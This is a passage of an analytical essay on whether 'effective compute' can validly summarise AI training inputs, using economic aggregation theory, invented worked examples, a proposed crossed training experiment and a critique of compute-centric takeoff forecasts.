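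So at least one assumption is wrong. Perhaps lower loss adds fewer points to a model that has already had extensive reasoning training, or GPT-4.5 also gained from better fine-tuning, or the break is smaller than the loss figures suggest. In the first case, loss could still summarize the pretraining inputs, but no fixed rate would convert a fall in loss into capability points.

The capability record also has breaks, at other dates. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company and found one roughly twofold speedup each for OpenAI, in 2024, and Anthropic, in late 2025. The public scores support the Anthropic speedup. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AECI's recent trend is even steeper, at 29 points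 a year in a METR graph that dprkay (2026) redrew in *dprkay's Shortform*.

People disagree about the cause. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a heavily redacted METR study from early November suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI, since nobody credits AI assistance for the 2024 speedup. dprkay expects both a jump from one unusually large model family and a moderate acceleration after it. A one-time change in the mix of training inputs stops raising the index after a while, but AI assistance could keep growing.

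### Output tokens as an input outside the index

On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed another reason for the mismatch between loss and capability. According to Techkoll's account of their research note, they argue that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, including those spent on reasoning before they answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. They also argue that OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this skill and the strength of the base model, and that both ECI and MCI allow flexible use of output tokens. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and METR has reviewed the note less than its full reports.

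If the hypothesis is right, inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, is one of the inputs that an index of training has to leave out. Leaving it out can cause problems if it interacts with the training inputs so that some models gain more from extra tokens than others. If ten times as many tokens added the same number of points to every model's score, the ranking of models would be the same at any token budget, and an index of the training inputs could still exist.

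Take an invented score that depends on pretraining compute P, RL compute R and the number of output tokens T:

score = 6 log₁₀ P + (2 + 2t) log₁₀ R, where t = log₁₀(T/1,000).

In this example, RL compute matters more relative to pretraining compute when the model is allowed more output tokens. For small changes, 1% more pretraining compute makes up for a cut of 6/(2 + 2t) percent in RL compute, where t is the number of tenfold increases in output tokens above 1,000. That is 3% with 1,000 output tokens, 1.5% with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000. The Leontief–Sono condition fails because the substitution rate between the two training inputs depends on output length, an input outside the group.

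| Output tokens | Model A (P = 100, R = 10) | Model B (P = 10, R = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 24 |

Model A is better with short answers and model B with long ones, so no single number assigned to each model's training can rank them correctly in both cases.

The ECI scores are weak evidence of such differences. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute for each answer. The Pro version scored less than half a point higher than the ordinary one for both o3 and GPT-5, about 2 points higher for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 3 points higher for GPT-5.5. The gap may have grown because newer models make better use of extra inference. But each score has an error of roughly two points in either direction, so the pattern could be chance, and the Pro versions may also differ in other ways.

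An analyst could address this problem by reporting a separate index for each token budget. GPT-5.5 might then have one effective-compute figure for short answers and a higher one for long ones. Alternatively, each model could use the number of tokens that gives its best results under a common rule, such as a fixed cost per task. The model's training and the rule then determine the best token count, much as a compute budget determines the best model size. The result is again a function of the training inputs, but only for that rule. If inference became ten times cheaper, the ranking could change without any new training.

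Part of o3's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5 may also come from its longer reasoning when tested, in which case the lead reflects both RL and inference. RL taught o3 to use this longer reasoning, so it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from each.

### What reasoning training was worth

To keep a single effective-compute number, forecasters have to express reasoning training as a multiplier on pretraining compute. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that multiplier at about ten, which would add one order of magnitude to a forecast of effective compute at about the time of o1.

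Kaplan's figures suggest that one multiplier can't cover even the models made in the following months. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of AECI points, and the tenfold gain describes the step from GPT-4o to o1 (15.5 points at equal loss), the other gains at nearly equal loss convert as follows.

| Comparison | AECI gain | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 4.4 |
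| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | 10 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 | 26 |

With the public ECI scores, o3's multiplier is about 21 instead of 26. These multipliers depend on the assumed scale, and some of the gains surely came from other changes after pretraining. Still, o3 had far more RL than o1, so it would be odd if both had the same multiplier. The value of reasoning training depends on how much of it a developer does, so a factor of ten could be right for only one amount.

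The multiplier also varies across tasks. On pretraining loss, it is 1 by definition. On capability tests, the evidence is less direct. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for a speedup at the time of the first reasoning models and found one in all except WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI had corrected the WeirdML V2 scores for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is out of reach, so an obvious floor or ceiling does not explain the missing speedup.

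Reasoning training may have helped on WeirdML even without a visible speedup. Progress from other sources might have slowed at the same time, or the data might be too noisy to show a modest change. But a tenfold jump in effective compute, on top of the normal trend, should be visible on any test that responds to effective compute. If there really was no speedup on WeirdML, reasoning training multiplied effective compute there by well under ten.

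Newsroom America's summary of METR's November update gives similar evidence. RL has improved models at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An average multiplier based mostly on mathematics and coding tests would therefore overstate how much reasoning training helps with choosing a research direction, one of the abilities that matter most in forecasts of AI speeding up its own development.

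### One dimension or several

One index can serve several capabilities only if they all rank combinations of inputs in the same order. Capability indexes build this requirement in. The standard method is an item-response model, which psychologists developed for human tests. It predicts model m's score on benchmark k as

1/(1 + e^(−a_k(θ_m − d_k))),

where θ_m is the model's capability, d_k is the difficulty of the benchmark and a_k is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model with a higher θ has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The fit will return a value of θ for each model whether or not the real scores agree on an order, and disagreement shows up only in the errors. The existence of ECI is therefore no evidence that capability has one dimension.

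Good predictions would be better evidence. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) test six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. One method first predicts the principal component of benchmark scores, the single weighted average that captures the most variation among models, and then uses it to predict how well models perform as agents. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* similarly uses AECI to predict METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. One number can evidently help predict results on quite different tests.

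However, such success is easy to obtain over a period of fast progress. Suppose two skills both improve by 10 points a year, and each model is above the trend at one skill and below it at the other by the same random amount, typically 3 points. Among models whose release dates have a standard deviation of one year, the average of the two skills explains 92% of the variation in them. Among models released within a few months of one another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 years, it explains only 31%. The trade-off between the skills, which is equally large in both cases, accounts for the remaining 69%.

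Most comparisons between old and new models do not test the several-outputs condition, because developers have increased nearly every input at once. A better test compares models of similar age whose developers chose different mixtures of inputs. GPT-4.5 and o3 were released within two months of each other, but GPT-4.5 had better pretraining and o3 had more RL. They rank in opposite orders on loss and on AECI, which is the clearest known violation of the condition among frontier models.

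One of those outputs, however, is loss, which few people care about for its own sake. A forecaster interested only in useful skills could accept that loss is a separate dimension and still hope that one index covers the rest. METR's results on judgment do not settle this, because a model that codes well and judges philosophy poorly still fits an item-response model if the philosophy test is harder. The condition fails only if two models rank in opposite orders on two skills, for instance if GPT-4.5 made better research judgments than o3 but was worse at programming. In the chess experiments, pass@1 and pass@16 could rank the same runs differently, so reversals can happen even between two useful measures on the same puzzles.

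The choice of tests also affects the index. Anthropic calculated AECI from 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the new graph moved slightly. Small movements are compatible with every benchmark ranking models alike, since removing 14 benchmarks would then add some noise but leave the expected order unchanged. It is also mildly reassuring that AECI and ECI differ by at most about 2 points for the seven models above, but both are broad averages on similar scales. A harder test would be to compare models with different amounts of RL on a narrow index made only of judgment tasks.

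## How to test whether an index exists

A single index can fit years of data closely even when no index can correctly summarize the inputs. Economists learned this by simulating economies, where they knew the true technology and could compare it with what a fitted formula implied.

### Good fits without an aggregate

In *Aggregate production functions and the explanation of wages*, Fisher (1970) built hundreds of artificial economies with two, four or eight firms each. Every firm had a Cobb–Douglas production function, so its output was a technology term times K^(1−s) × L^s, where K is machines and L is labor. The exponent s differed between firms, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 in some of the economies. Workers moved until every firm paid the same wage, but machines stayed where they were. Such an economy has no single quantity of capital. Fisher added up the machines anyway, weighting each firm's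 machines by their average rental price over 20 years, and fitted one Cobb–Douglas function to the totals.

The fits typically explained about 99% of the variation in output, and most of them also predicted wages well, which surprised Fisher. Felipe and McCombie (2010), in *On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions*, describe the design in detail. Fredholm (2009), in *Production Functions Behaving Badly*, recreated it in 990 experiments and got the same result, with a correlation coefficient above 0.90 in 98% of them and above 0.99 in 85%.

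Fisher found that the fitted function worked well as long as labor's share of income stayed roughly constant, whatever the reason for that. Felipe and McCombie explain this with an accounting identity. The value of output V always equals wages plus profits:

V = wL + rJ,

where w is the wage, J is the value of capital and r is the profit rate. If profits are a constant share a of output, and the weighted average of wage growth and profit-rate growth is a steady λ, then the identity alone implies

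V = constant × e^(λt) × J^a × L^(1−a).

This looks like a Cobb–Douglas function with steady technical progress, but it doesn't describe how firms produce anything. In a simulation by Nelson and Winter, firms used machines and workers in fixed proportions and found better methods by searching or imitating. Cobb–Douglas functions fitted to the simulated data still often explained more than 99% of the variation. Anwar Shaikh made the same point in 1974 by plotting data points that spelled the word HUMBUG and fitting a Cobb–Douglas function to them almost perfectly.

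The efficiency gain is defined as effective compute divided by physical compute, so the growth factor of effective compute always equals the growth factor of physical compute times that of the efficiency gain. A historical breakdown into hardware and software will therefore add up whether or not algorithms act as a multiplier on compute. A regression of loss or benchmark scores on compute could fit poorly, so a good fit provides some information, but little about substitution rates because the inputs rose together.

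### Inputs that rose together

In a hypothetical history, each time compute rises by an order of magnitude, algorithmic efficiency rises by half an order of magnitude and scores rise by 15 points. Three formulas fit this history perfectly.

| Points per tenfold rise in compute | Points per tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency | Forecast if compute stops and algorithms improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|
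| 10 | 10 | +10 |
| 15 | 0 | no change |
| 0 | 30 | +30 |

Scale dependence is just as hard to detect. If c and a are the orders of magnitude of compute and algorithmic efficiency gained so far, the term c × (a − c/2) is zero for every past model. An analyst can therefore add any multiple of this term without changing the fit, but adding it makes the substitution rate between compute and algorithms depend on scale.

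Real developers did not move in such perfect step, and estimates of algorithmic progress rely on the deviations. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that these deviations are not random. He criticizes the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues for treating algorithmic quality as a function of the calendar year alone. Some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

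The direction of the error depends on that choice. If developers with better algorithms also gather more data, the regression attributes part of the benefit of their algorithms to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If good algorithms let a developer stay ahead with less data, the estimate comes out too high. For a simplified model in which only data limits the loss, Whitfill derives

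estimated rate − true rate = −(g + d) × c/(V + c).

Here g is the true yearly rate of progress, d is the yearly growth of log dataset size, and c is now the covariance between log dataset size and the hidden part of algorithmic quality. V is the variation in log dataset size that remains after removing its time trend. If g is 0.45, d is 0.8 and c is 0.2 (invented values), the estimated rate is 0.24 when V is 1 and 0.03 when V is 0.4. The error grows as dataset sizes stay closer to their time trend.

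Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. A true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody knows.

Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04, a hint that selection led the study to overstate algorithmic progress. If selection explained the whole difference, the overstatement would be about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and Besiroglu's team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

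### An estimate with a fixed slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid part of this problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed

capability = k log(compute) + b,

with a natural logarithm. The slope k is the return to compute, and b measures the quality of the recipe.

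Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. With k fixed at that value, each model's score and compute determine its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The fixed slope builds in a constant multiplier. For two recipes with qualities b₁ and b₂, the compute-equivalent gain is e^((b₂−b₁)/k), and compute does not appear in it. If the slopes are k₁ and k₂ instead, the gain becomes

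e^((b₂−b₁)/k₁) × F^(k₂/k₁ − 1),

where F is the compute of the new recipe's run. The estimated slopes do differ between families.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The difference between the slopes for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 is probably an artifact. If it were real, the newer recipe's advantage would shrink by 60% with every tenfold increase in compute. But each slope comes from about four models, and Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the one for Llama 3.1. Meta also trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so that family's slope reflects adding parameters while holding data fixed. The slope could be different if compute were split optimally between parameters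 and data.

Other analyses of the same data give different rates. Estimating k from all models at once, which mixes the effects of compute and better recipes, lowers the estimate to about 3-fold a year. Regressing capability on compute and release date together raises it to about 20-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including progress in post-training.

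The Rosetta Stone team acknowledged that the gain might depend on scale but did not have the data to find out. They would have needed models with up-to-date recipes at very different amounts of compute, but frontier developers tend to put their best methods into their largest runs. The team measured how fast capability rose within narrow bands of compute. If the multiplier and k were both constant, the rate should be the same in every band. The measured rate was about 0.3 units a year near 10^24 FLOP, 0.7 to 0.8 just below 10^25, and 0.2 near 3 × 10^25. Each band contained only a handful of models, so these differences could easily be noise.

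### Parametric tests

Brown concluded in 1980 that economists should justify aggregates empirically, and asked for data detailed enough to test the conditions. Econometricians already had a method. Berndt and Christensen (1974), in *Testing for the existence of a consistent aggregate index of labor inputs*, asked whether different kinds of labor in the United States could share one index. Their approach uses the translog function, which allows every pair of inputs to interact:

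ln F = a₀ + Σ aᵢ ln xᵢ + ½ ΣΣ bᵢⱼ ln xᵢ ln xⱼ.

Let eᵢ be the percentage rise in output from 1% more of input i. In a translog function, eᵢ = aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ ln xⱼ. Suppose the group is pretraining compute P and RL compute R, and tool quality Z lies outside it. The Leontief–Sono condition says that e_P/e_R must not change with Z, which requires

e_R × b_PZ = e_P × b_RZ.

An analyst estimates the coefficients and checks whether the two sides differ by more than sampling error.

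The invented function √(PR) + PZ from earlier fails the test. At P = R = 2 and Z = 1, e_P is 0.75 and e_R is 0.25. Better tools raise e_P and lower e_R at the same rate, so b_PZ is 0.125 and b_RZ is −0.125. The left side of the test equation is then 0.031 and the right side is −0.094. Because the two sides differ, no index exists. For √(PR) × Z, both interaction coefficients are zero, so the function passes.

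The weakness appears when an analyst treats the translog as the exact production function, because the equation then has to hold for all input values. Only two kinds of translog function satisfy it. In one, both interaction coefficients are zero, so Z multiplies output by a factor that doesn't depend on P or R. In the other, e_P/e_R is constant, so the index has the form P^a × R^b. Many legitimate indexes fit neither description. For example, if output were PR/(P + R) + Z, then PR/(P + R) would be a perfect index of the two kinds of compute, but the exact test could still reject it.

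According to Aizcorbe's *A note on empirical tests of separability and the 'approximation' view*, Denny and Fuss identified a limitation of the exact tests and proposed an alternative. They treated the translog as a Taylor approximation to an unknown function and derived restrictions for that case. The equation then has to hold only at the point of approximation, so the test permits more kinds of index, but its result applies only at that point. *Functional Separability and the Existence of Consistent Aggregates in U.S. Manufacturing* presents a third method as preferable to both. For AI training, a result at 10^20 FLOP would be little evidence about whether an index exists at 10^26 FLOP.

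### Tests without a functional form

In the early 1980s, the economist Hal Varian developed tests that use the prices and quantities of inputs that buyers chose, and need no formula for the production function. If a buyer picked bundle A when bundle B cost less, A must have been worth more to the buyer. The first step is to check that such comparisons never form a cycle within the group of inputs being summarized. The second is to search for index values and index prices that make the group's choices consistent with the choices of the other inputs.

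Applying these tests to AI developers would require data on each company's spending on every input, which companies do not publish. The tests also require that relative prices change, that companies choose their inputs well, and that the technology stays the same across observations. Even full records would reveal little about whether one index can summarize pretraining and RL compute, because their relative price barely changes, so developers' choices would seldom contradict any index.

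An experimenter who measures output directly does not need prices. They can look for reversals, where one combination of P and R does better than another with one recipe but worse with a second. A single reversal too large to be noise rules out an index that covers both recipes.

A reversal can appear only between two combinations where one has more pretraining compute and the other has more RL compute. Three pretraining budgets and three RL budgets give 9 combinations and 36 pairs, but only nine of those pairs meet this condition. In the other 27, one combination has at least as much of both inputs, so it wins at any substitution rate as long as more compute helps. A coarse grid can also miss a failure of the index, since substitution rates can shift without changing the order of any pair in the grid.

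### A training experiment with 36 cells

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The alternative is to find an event that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, though a developer short of chips has a reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

An experiment could cross two recipes, two corpora, three pretraining budgets and three RL budgets, for a total of 36 cells. Suppose the pretraining budgets are 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, and the RL budgets are 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. Three RL runs can start from each pretrained model, so the experiment needs only 12 pretraining runs. Running every cell once would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, excluding tuning, which is roughly a millionth of the compute for a frontier pretraining run.

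Existing studies cover parts of this design. Patel and Han crossed recipes with corpora, Gundlach and colleagues undid algorithmic changes separately and together, and Shen and colleagues crossed pretraining with RL. Crossing all four inputs would show whether the trade-off in one part depends on the others.

| Condition | What to compare | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe is a constant multiplier on pretraining compute | The new recipe's gain at each pretraining budget | The gain changes with the budget |
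| Recipe and corpus gains multiply | The gain from changing both, against the two separate gains | The joint gain differs from the product |
| Pretraining inputs have an index that leaves out RL | The recipe's and corpus's gains at each RL budget | A gain changes with RL compute |
| Pretraining and RL compute have a common index | Their substitution rate under each recipe and corpus | The rate changes with the recipe or corpus |
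| That index is homothetic | Their substitution rate before and after both budgets rise tenfold | The rate changes |

Gains here are compute-equivalent gains, which the experimenter reads off the old recipe's curve with the same corpus and RL budget.

The experimenter has to tune each recipe separately at each budget, or a badly chosen learning rate will look like an interaction. Both corpora should also be large enough to supply fresh text for the biggest run. Otherwise the amount of unique text becomes a fifth input that varies with the pretraining budget.

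### A worked example

The scores below are invented. All four cells use the same corpus and 10^19 FLOP of pretraining.

| | Low RL budget | High RL budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 40 | 50 |
| New recipe | 46 | 59 |

The new recipe adds 6 points with little RL and 9 points with more, an interaction of 3 points. The pretraining inputs may still have an index, because a point may correspond to a different increase in compute at each RL budget. Runs at other pretraining budgets can be used to measure that increase. For example, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute might add 10 points for the old recipe at the low RL budget and 15 points at the high one. The new recipe would then be equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(6/10), or about 4, at the low RL budget and by 10^(9/15), also about 4, at the high one. An index requires these multipliers to be equal, as they are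 in these cells.

Now suppose a tenfold increase adds 10 points in both columns. The gain at the high RL budget is then 10^(9/10), or about 8. Two pretrained models with equal effective compute at the low RL budget would score differently at the high one, so the index fails. The same four scores are consistent with the index existing or failing, so the test needs the slope in each column as well as the 2 × 2 table.

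### Seed noise

Training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different scores. If the standard deviation is 1 point and each cell has one run, the difference between two cells has a standard error of 1.4 points and the 3-point interaction has a standard error of 2 points, so the interaction could easily be chance. Small errors in points also become large errors in compute. If scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 95% interval for an estimated fourfold gain in effective compute is about 2 to 7.5 times.

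Failing to find an interaction is therefore weak evidence that an index exists. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a change in the gain would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. In the first version of the example, showing that the two gains differ by less than 25% would take at least 12 runs per cell, even if the slopes were known exactly.

Starting several RL runs from one pretrained model helps with some of these comparisons. A lucky pretraining run raises the scores at both RL budgets, so much of its effect cancels when the experimenter compares the recipe's advantage at those two budgets. The effect doesn't cancel in comparisons between pretraining budgets. Repeating only the RL stage would therefore make the recipe's gain look more certain than it is, so a proper repeat has to include pretraining.

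Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one, so the experimenter should name the main comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

### Several outputs

Testing whether one index works for several skills requires no further training. The experimenter scores all 36 models on a test of each skill, such as programming, mathematics and research judgment, and checks whether the substitution rates agree across tests. Pass@1 and pass@16 should count as separate outputs.

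The nine informative pairs in each grid of pretraining and RL budgets are a better check than the correlation between tests across all 36 models, because larger budgets tend to raise every score.

Each test also adds measurement error. If a model answers half of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is more than the seed noise in the example. Giving all the models the same questions reduces the error in comparisons between them. The experimenter can also repeat each test with 1,000 and 10,000 output tokens per question to see whether the models' ranking changes.

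## Approximate indexes and the forecasts built on them

In most experiments on small models, the exact conditions fail somewhere, so forecasters rely on approximate indexes. The size of the errors depends on how developers divide their compute and how much the proportions of the inputs shift.

### When total FLOP is good enough

Suppose that a developer spends P FLOP on pretraining and R on RL, and that the model's capability is F(P, R). Small changes in the two amounts change capability by

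dF = F_P dP + F_R dR,

where F_P and F_R are the gains from one more FLOP in each stage. If the split is optimal, these gains are equal, because otherwise the developer could improve the model by moving a FLOP from one stage to the other. Calling the common gain m gives

dF = m(dP + dR) = m dC,

where C is total compute. For small changes, only the total matters. The result holds for any number of uses and needs neither weak separability nor homotheticity. Like Hicks's theorem, it relies on fixed relative prices, since a FLOP costs about the same in every use.

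In an invented example, output is √(PR), where P and R are the units of compute spent on pretraining and RL, and the total budget is 100 units. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives an output of 50, and one more unit in either stage raises output to about 50.5. A modest error in the split lowers output only slightly, to about 49 with 60 units in pretraining and 40 in RL, but a split of 80 and 20 lowers it to 40.

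Total FLOP is a poor index when one stage gets far too little compute. With 95 units in pretraining and 5 in RL, output is 21.8. Another unit of pretraining adds 0.11, while another unit of RL adds 2.08. If the developer moves 5 units from pretraining to RL, output rises to 30 while total FLOP stays the same. A forecaster who tracks only the total would have to attribute this 38% improvement to better algorithms.

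The split also has to be optimal for the output the forecaster wants to predict. When a company over-trains a small model, the split is not optimal for loss. For the over-trained model with 7.4 billion parameters described earlier, doubling the parameters would lower loss about 2.7 times as much as doubling the tokens, although both changes add the same compute. Total FLOP is therefore not a valid index of loss in this case, even for small changes.

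### Weights that change with the inputs

If FLOP are worth more in one stage than in the other, an index can weight them accordingly. The Divisia index, which François Divisia proposed in 1926, grows at a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates:

growth of index = s_P × growth of P + s_R × growth of R.

Here s_P is pretraining's share of the total value of the inputs, with each FLOP valued at its marginal product:

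s_P = F_P P/(F_P P + F_R R).

RL's share, s_R, is the remainder. The shares are updated continuously as the inputs change. Economists can seldom observe marginal products, so they normally use each input's share of costs instead, assuming that firms pay for each input in proportion to what it contributes.

That substitution does not help here. When a FLOP costs the same in both stages, pretraining's cost share is P/(P + R), and the formula reduces to (dP + dR)/(P + R), the growth rate of total FLOP. A Divisia index weighted by cost shares is therefore the same as total FLOP. Correcting for an underfunded stage requires an estimate of how much more a FLOP is worth in that stage than in the other.

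Data on inputs come in periods, such as years or model generations, so analysts need a version with discrete steps. The Törnqvist index uses the average of each share at the start and end of the period:

ln(I₁/I₀) = s̄_P ln(P₁/P₀) + s̄_R ln(R₁/R₀),

where s̄ is the average share and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end.

A Divisia index adds up the inputs' weighted growth rates over time, so its value may depend on the order in which the inputs changed. In 1973, the economist Charles Hulten showed that every path between the same two points gives the same result if the inputs have a homothetic aggregator and the weights come from its marginal products. Each input's weight then equals the percentage rise in the aggregator from 1% more of that input. The weighted growth rates therefore add up to the change in the aggregator's logarithm, which depends only on the start and end points.

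The earlier example P + √R is not homothetic. It has an output of 3 at P = 1 and R = 4, and again at P = 2 and R = 1. A Divisia index that starts at the first point and ends at the second can give any of these answers:

| Path | Change in the index |
|---|---|
| Raise P, then cut R | +4% |
| Move along the isoquant | None |
| Cut R, then raise P | −6% |

If a developer raised P, cut R, cut P and then raised R, ending with exactly the original inputs, the index would still have risen by 11%. Updating the weights reduces the error of a fixed-weight index, but it can't produce a valid aggregator when none exists.

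### A large shift toward RL

Suppose a developer starts with 95 units of pretraining compute and 5 of RL compute, then increases pretraining 4-fold to 380 and RL 36-fold to 180. RL's share of the total rises from 5% to 32%, the same change that Shen and colleagues measured for their smallest chess model as its budget grew.

Total compute rises from 100 to 560, or 5.6-fold. The average shares are 0.814 for pretraining and 0.186 for RL, so the Törnqvist index rises by a factor of

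4^0.814 × 36^0.186 ≈ 6.0.

The gap between 5.6 and 6.0 comes entirely from approximating a long path with one step. If the developer makes the same change in two equal steps, doubling pretraining and raising RL sixfold each time, the two-step index rises 5.7-fold. With more steps it approaches 5.6.

Now suppose an RL FLOP is initially worth ten pretraining FLOP at the margin, but the two are worth the same by the end. RL's initial share of the value is then 50/(95 + 50), or 34%, instead of 5%, and its final share is still 32%. The index now rises about 8.3-fold, so total FLOP understates the increase by about a third.

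| Value of an RL FLOP in pretraining FLOP | Rise in total FLOP | Rise in Törnqvist index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the start and 1 at the end | 5.6-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 10 at the start and 1 at the end | 5.6-fold | 8.3-fold |
| 10 at the start and 10 at the end | 5.6-fold | 14.5-fold |

In the middle case, RL's share of the value hardly changes even though its share of compute rises more than sixfold. The index behaves almost exactly like P^(2/3) R^(1/3), which would also rise 8.3-fold. The last case matters because a developer may still have too little RL at the end of the period. Physical compute is the same in all three rows, so the index's growth depends on marginal values that nobody has published for frontier models.

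Is a factor of ten plausible? When scores rise with the logarithm of compute in each stage, an RL FLOP is worth

(RL's gain per tenfold increase/RL compute) ÷ (pretraining's gain per tenfold increase/pretraining compute)

pretraining FLOP. For the largest chess model, the ratio of the two gains was about 0.39 at the best split. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If the same ratio of gains applied to it, an RL FLOP would have been worth 0.39/0.0375, or about ten pretraining FLOP. A result from chess can't establish the value for a large language model, but the assumption isn't extreme. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* likewise argues that training techniques turn compute into capability at different rates, and that reasoning training probably yields more at the margin in current frontier models.

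### Shares that companies publish

Anthropic has published more about its compute than most developers, but not the shares this calculation needs. According to its filing for a stock-market listing, its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development includes experiments and abandoned runs as well as the training of released models, so its share does not measure training compute.

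Anthropic gave a different breakdown in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute from July 13 to 20, and research driven by AI took about 12%. These categories describe the purpose of the work and who directed it, so they don't show how compute was split between pretraining and RL. A single week is also too short to show the split for a whole model, since a company may do most of its pretraining in one month and most of its RL in another.

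Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose more detailed records. Each company would log the GPU-hours of every workload, along with details such as the chip type, model, code, and data used. An auditor could use such a log to separate pretraining from RL. The public disclosure they propose is coarser, because it is meant to show whether a company has moved compute away from improving capabilities. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

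Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have reasons to evade it. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error around 6% even then. An error of 6 percentage points would exceed an RL share of 5% but would be tolerable for a share of 32%.

### Takeoff in units of effective compute

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson also led the work that introduced the compute-equivalent gain.

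The calculation begins with the "effective FLOP gap," the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI for the most demanding cognitive tasks to the amount needed for the 20% level. The model then tracks how quickly developers cross that gap by buying more compute and finding better algorithms. As AI automates more tasks, it also contributes more to AI research, so progress speeds up.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the forecast uses the single index. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold, physical compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year and crosses the gap in 3.7 years, ignoring the acceleration. The calculation assumes that tripling physical compute is as useful as tripling algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that every cognitive task has a place on the same effective-compute scale.

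The result is fairly safe if both inputs keep growing at the rates analysts measured. If physical compute stops growing, the result depends on which of two assumptions is right, and both fit the same history. With a constant multiplier, algorithms alone would cross the gap in 8.4 years. But if part of the threefold annual gain came from an older algorithm whose advantage grows as C^0.2, the fourfold annual growth in compute was contributing a factor of 4^0.2, or 1.32. Without that factor, algorithmic efficiency would grow only 2.3-fold a year, and crossing the gap would take 11.2 years.

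### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this approach to the whole economy. It simulates how investment in AI produces effective compute, effective compute automates work, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. Epoch AI justifies using effective compute by calling it a "sufficient statistic" for tracking AI capabilities, meaning that once effective compute is known, the inputs behind it give no further information about capabilities.

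In GATE, one dollar buys hardware that performs H FLOP a year, and software makes each FLOP worth S effective FLOP. An effective FLOP per year therefore costs

1/(H × S).

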